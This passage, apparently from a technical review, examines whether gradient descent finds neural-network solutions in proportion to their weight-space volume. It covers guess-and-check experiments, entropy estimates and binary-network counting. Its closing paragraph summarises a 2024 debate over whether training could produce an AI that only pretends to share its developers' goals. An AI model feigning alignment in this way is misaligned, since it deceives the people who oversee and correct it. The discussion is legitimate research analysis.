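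A region's total volume could still be linked to the chance of ending there. Smith and Le show that if SGD's noise were like the noise in Langevin dynamics, the chance of finding the weights near a given minimum would be proportional to the evidence for that minimum. Scherlis and Belrose hope that something similar holds for real training, so that the optimizer reaches each region with probability roughly proportional to its volume, even though it doesn't sample evenly within regions.

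Training without noise can also fail to find regions in proportion to their volume. Suppose a single weight starts anywhere between 0 and 10 with equal probability, and the loss has two equally deep valleys with a ridge between them at 5. Gradient descent ends in each valley half of the time, because half of the starting points lead to each. But if the low-loss region is 1 wide in the left valley and 0.1 wide in the right one, volume predicts odds of ten to one in favor of the left. Scherlis and Belrose propose estimating the size of the set of starting points that lead to a given valley in real networks, which would directly test the volume hypothesis.

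### Comparing SGD with a Bayesian sampler

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020) ran an early test in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, using functions instead of regions. They trained between 10,000 and a million copies of a network on the same two-class data, each from a new random start, and counted how often each set of test labels appeared. They compared these frequencies with the probability of the same labels under Bayesian sampling. Their measure was function probability, $P(f)$, under a Gaussian prior on the weights, restricted to functions that fit the training data.

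The two probabilities correlated closely for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, on images, film reviews and radar data. They also did so for Adam and three other optimizers. Since the Bayesian probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, Mingard and colleagues concluded that the architecture is the main reason networks generalize and that the optimizer makes a smaller but measurable difference. For instance, changing Adam's batch size shifted the frequencies, and changing the learning rate could undo the shift.

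Their comparison avoids the problem in the quadratic example because the weights' position inside a region doesn't matter if the labels are the same. Its main weakness is that the Bayesian probabilities came from Gaussian processes, which leave out feature learning. The sample size also limits the test to functions that training finds fairly often. A million runs are too few to estimate the probability of a function that SGD finds once in a billion runs, even if Bayesian sampling would find it more often.

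### Guessing until the data fit

Another test samples the weights directly. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues drew random weights until a network labeled every training example correctly, a method they called guess and check. They drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1, so the resulting network is a random sample, by Lebesgue volume, from the networks in that box that fit the training data. With very few training examples, guess and check had test accuracy comparable to SGD's. They proposed the volume hypothesis as the explanation.

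Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, found that the comparison between SGD and guessing had put SGD at a disadvantage. They used each method to fit 2,000 small convolutional networks to 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. When SGD also started from weights between −1 and 1, its average test accuracy was 83.6%, against 82.8% for guessing. Such large weights produce large output scores, so once the network labels every training image correctly, the loss is tiny, the gradients vanish and training stops. With standard initialization, SGD reached 96.3%. Guessing didn't improve with the smaller weights, because rescaling a ReLU layer doesn't change the predicted labels.

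At this size, SGD does not sample fitting networks in proportion to their volume. A random fitting network made more than four times as many test errors as a trained one. Peleg and Hein also ran SGD on networks they had found by guessing, all of which already fit the data, and nearly all of them improved. They conclude that the networks that generalize best fill only a small part of the volume.

Peleg and Hein also dispute a claim by Chiang and colleagues that widening a network increases the volume of good solutions. Chiang and colleagues compared networks with similar loss after dividing each network's output scores by the product of its layers' norms. When Peleg and Hein divided instead by an estimate of how sensitive the scores are to the input, the trend reversed. Without dividing by either, width made almost no difference to guessing but clearly helped SGD. Extra depth made guessing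 worse and usually didn't help SGD.

These experiments stop at 32 examples because guessing soon becomes infeasible. With two classes, coin flips label all 32 examples correctly about once in four billion tries. With ten classes and 600 examples, the chance that random labels are all correct is one in $10^{600}$.

### What theorems show about guessing

Theorems can cover cases that guessing weights at random cannot. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) study networks that learn a matrix from a limited number of measurements. The true matrix has low rank, meaning that all its rows are weighted sums of a few rows. Their measure is a prior in which the weights are independent and scaled down as the network gets wider.

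They prove that with certain activation functions, such as tanh or none at all, guessing gets worse as width increases, until it does no better than a random network chosen without looking at the data. In a two-layer network without an activation function, this happens because each entry of the product matrix is a sum of many random terms. The entries become independent as width goes to infinity, so learning some of them gives no information about the rest. Gradient descent from small weights is known to do well on this task, so the optimizer is necessary here. They also prove that guessing becomes perfect as depth increases, for networks without activation functions and with a Gaussian prior that keeps the product's norm fixed. A product of many random matrices is close to rank one, so a deep network's prior favors the kind of answer the task requires.

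A more favorable result for ReLU networks comes from Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*. They draw weights uniformly from a box, between $-M$ and $M$, and keep only networks that fit the training data. If a small network of width $w$ and depth $d$ could also explain the data, the error of a random fitting network of width $W$ and depth $D$ is, with high probability, at most about

$$\frac{w\,d\,W\,D}{n}$$

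for $n$ examples, up to logarithms and constants. The large network has roughly $W^2D$ weights, so the guarantee can be much better than one based on their number. The proof places the small network inside the large one and shows that many of the remaining weights can vary without spoiling the fit. Earlier work had done this by counting discrete weights. With continuous weights an exact copy has zero volume, so Madhow and Wang had to show that all the weights can move a little at once.

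The size of the box has little effect on this guarantee, which weakens with the logarithm of $M$. But the guarantee is weak for networks of practical size. With $W = 1{,}000$, $D = 10$, $w = 10$, $d = 2$, 784 inputs between −1 and 1, $M = 1$ and a tolerance of 0.1, the bound would fall below 100% only with about 6.5 million examples, even if the unspecified constant were 1. Doubling $M$ raises that number by about 4%. The theorem proves that guessing can generalize, but it does not compare guessing with gradient descent.

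### Entropy in a bounded weight space

Physicists have long had methods for measuring volumes too small to find by random sampling. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (Zhang, 2022) applied one to small ReLU networks that had to separate the two arms of a spiral. Entropy here is the logarithm of the fraction of a box that a region fills. In the box, every weight lies between $-2/\sqrt{W}$ and $2/\sqrt{W}$, where $W$ is the network's width. The size of the box reflects the usual scale of weights in training.

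With 40 training points, networks trained with Adam had test accuracies between 71% and 78%. The volume-weighted average for networks in the box with the same training loss was between 83% and 87%. So training again did not sample in proportion to volume, but this time the trained networks had lower test accuracy than a random sample would have had.

*High-entropy Advantage in Neural Networks' Generalizability* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; published in *npj Artificial Intelligence* in April 2026) extended the method to larger networks and several tasks. At low training loss, the networks that filled the most volume generally generalized better than those SGD found. The advantage was smaller in wider networks, and in one task it disappeared when the network was wide enough.

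Yang and colleagues use the same box, from $-2/\sqrt{W}$ to $2/\sqrt{W}$. They state that changing its size does not change the results qualitatively, but their preprint gives no measurements for other sizes. Such measurements would be useful because, in a ReLU classifier without biases, the size of the box affects which networks have a low loss, though not which labels are common. Suppose the classifier has three layers and two classes. It labels a training example correctly if its loss on that example is below 0.69, but a loss below 0.01 requires the correct score to exceed the other by 4.6. Doubling the box multiplies every score by 8, so a network that only just meets this requirement in the larger box would have a difference of 0.58 in the smaller one, and a loss of 0.45.

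Requiring a low loss in a small box therefore selects networks whose scores are unusually large for the size of their weights. Peleg and Hein found that networks with larger margins, in a similar sense, tended to have better test accuracy. Part of the high-entropy advantage could come from this selection, which is absent in guess and check. It is probably not the whole explanation, since Zhang also found high test accuracy when requiring only correct labels.

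A follow-up, *The Grokked Illusion* (Zhang, Chan and colleagues, 2026), uses a different bound, fixing the norm of all the weights at 30. It compares two small transformers that add numbers modulo 67, one trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, and the other sampled by volume. Both had a test accuracy of 100%. After each had memorized 500 random examples, the AdamW network's accuracy on the original task fell to about 75%, while the sampled network's stayed near 95%.

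The weights differed greatly even before this. In one attention matrix, the AdamW network used the equivalent of about 2 directions and the sampled network about 97. This difference would be very surprising if AdamW sampled networks by volume at this norm. The comparison is limited because it started from only one network of each kind, and their training losses were about 0.14 and 0.37. But two networks can clearly have the same test accuracy without being equally typical of the volume.

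### Counting binary networks

Pakman and colleagues thought the amount of data might explain the disagreement. Guessing had done worse than SGD in experiments with at most 32 examples, while the high-entropy results came from larger datasets. They therefore studied training sets of 30, 300 and 600 images from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, each with ten classes.

They wanted to know how many settings of their binary weights, $g(A, Q)$, give $A$ correct training labels and $Q$ correct test labels. They estimated it with the Wang–Landau algorithm, a random walk that corrects its own estimate as it goes. Each step proposes flipping a few weights, typically between three and nine, and accepts the change with probability

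$$\min\left(1,\; \frac{g(A,Q)}{g(A',Q')}\right),$$

where the primes mark the proposed setting. The walk therefore prefers combinations of accuracies that it currently believes to be rare. After each step, it multiplies its estimate for the current combination by a factor greater than 1, which discourages it from returning. Once it has visited all combinations about equally often, it starts a new round with a smaller factor. When the factor is almost exactly 1, the estimates are proportional to the true counts.

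To save time, they ran four or six walks in overlapping ranges of accuracy and exchanged settings between them. They considered only networks that made at most five training errors and whose test accuracy fell within a band ten percentage points wide. Even so, the longest run took 645 hours.

Among networks with no training errors, the count peaks sharply at one test accuracy, so a randomly chosen one will almost certainly have an accuracy close to that peak. Pakman and colleagues compared this accuracy with those reached by gradient descent on the full training set (GD) and by SGD. The "deeper" network has one more convolutional layer than the base network, and the "wider" one has twice as many hidden units. The table shows how far GD and SGD lead random sampling in test accuracy, in percentage points, with 30, 300 and 600 training examples.

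| Data and network | GD: 30 | 300 | 600 | SGD: 30 | 300 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

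Every lead shrank between 30 and 300 examples. Between 300 and 600, gradient descent's lead grew for the deeper MNIST network, and SGD's grew slightly for that network and for the base and deeper Fashion-MNIST networks. These increases were small compared with the variation between training runs, which was often around five points.

Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce, and that the architecture matters more as data increase. Gradient descent's lead in accuracy over random sampling does shrink with more data, but partly because both methods are approaching 100%. Judged by the ratio of their test errors, the methods converge on Fashion-MNIST but not on MNIST. On MNIST with the base network, random sampling made 1.7 times as many test errors as gradient descent with 30 examples, and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio fell from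 1.7 to 1.4.

Gradient descent also did better than the typical fitting network in every case. With 600 examples, it trained the base MNIST network to 88.5% accuracy, while nearly all fitting networks were close to 75.0%. Because their accuracies are so tightly clustered, gradient descent was still finding very rare networks. The trend suggests that the gap might close with more data, but it didn't close in any of these experiments.

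The number of examples can't be the only factor either. Zhang's spiral networks were trained on only 40 points, yet random sampling beat Adam. The spiral lies in a plane, so 40 points cover it much better than 40 images cover the possible images of digits. The important factor may be how far the data narrow down the answer.

The effect of width is also inconsistent. In Pakman and colleagues' experiments, random sampling did better with the wider network in five of six comparisons, by up to 2.4 points. Peleg and Hein saw almost no effect, Zhang found that wider networks did worse, and Alexander and colleagues proved that wider networks do worse in the setting they studied.

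### What counting settles

A network with binary weights has finitely many weight settings, so the natural measure of a region is the number of settings it contains. Relabeling the settings one-to-one doesn't change these counts, so no Jacobian correction is needed. Binary weights also have no adjustable scale, so ReLU layers can't be rescaled.

A network's volume also depends on how its weights are encoded. Suppose a program stores each weight as two bits and reads it as +1 if both bits are 1 and as −1 otherwise. It can express exactly the same networks as a program that uses one bit per weight, but three of the four bit patterns now mean −1. A network with 1,000 more negative weights than another therefore has $3^{1000}$, or about $10^{477}$, times as many encodings. One bit per weight is the obvious choice for a binary network, but the choice is less obvious for ordinary networks, since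 floating-point formats put far more values near zero than an even grid does.

Counting the binary weight settings also doesn't make gradient descent independent of the coordinates. Gradient descent can't change a binary weight in small steps, so Pakman and colleagues trained with BinaryConnect, which stores a real number for each weight and uses only its sign when computing the output. The optimizer updates these real numbers, which the count leaves out, and their scale affects how easily a sign flips.

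### Volume as a consequence of simplicity bias

Pakman and colleagues doubt that an explanation should start from volume. They argue that good solutions fill much of the space of weights that fit the training data because the map from weights to functions favors simple functions, and the functions we want networks to learn are often simple. Their version of the hypothesis concerns this whole space, whereas Fan and colleagues and Scherlis and Belrose measure the region around one network.

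Guess and check, which samples random networks until one fits the data, illustrates the argument. If a random network implements the target function with probability $p$, the method needs at most about $1/p$ tries on average, so it effectively chooses among roughly $1/p$ functions, however many the architecture can represent. As in the bound based on $P(f)$, the number of examples needed grows only with $\log(1/p)$, so a simple target, which has a larger $p$, needs few. The volume of good solutions follows from the preference for simple functions and is not a separate explanation.

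They also call volume "either tautological or ill-defined" as a basic explanation, because whether a network generalizes depends on the test data. Suppose a network has learned to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. If we changed the rule for all future images, the same region of weight space would have the same volume and the same training loss, but its networks would generalize badly. Volume alone therefore can't explain the difference between the two cases, but a preference for simple functions can, because it implies good generalization only if the true rule is simple.

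This is a good argument about the order of explanation, but it still needs a measure, because a function is probable only under some distribution over weights. In tanh networks, a wider distribution of initial weights was enough to weaken the preference for simple functions. The argument also doesn't establish that training prefers simple functions to the same degree. Gradient descent's lead in their own experiments reflects a difference between the functions that training finds and those that are common.

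Researchers also disagreed about what to count in a 2024 dispute over deceptive AI. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* (2023) had considered the argument that training might produce an AI that only pretends to share its developers' goals, because many more possible goals would lead an AI to pretend than would make it behave well sincerely. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope replied in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024) that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalize, since far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than succeed on both. Critics, including the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, argued for counting weight settings or programs instead of functions, which gives simple functions more weight and removes the false prediction about generalization. This answers the objection to counting, but it doesn't settle whether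 training is likely to produce deceptive networks, because nobody in the dispute had an estimate of how much of weight space they fill.
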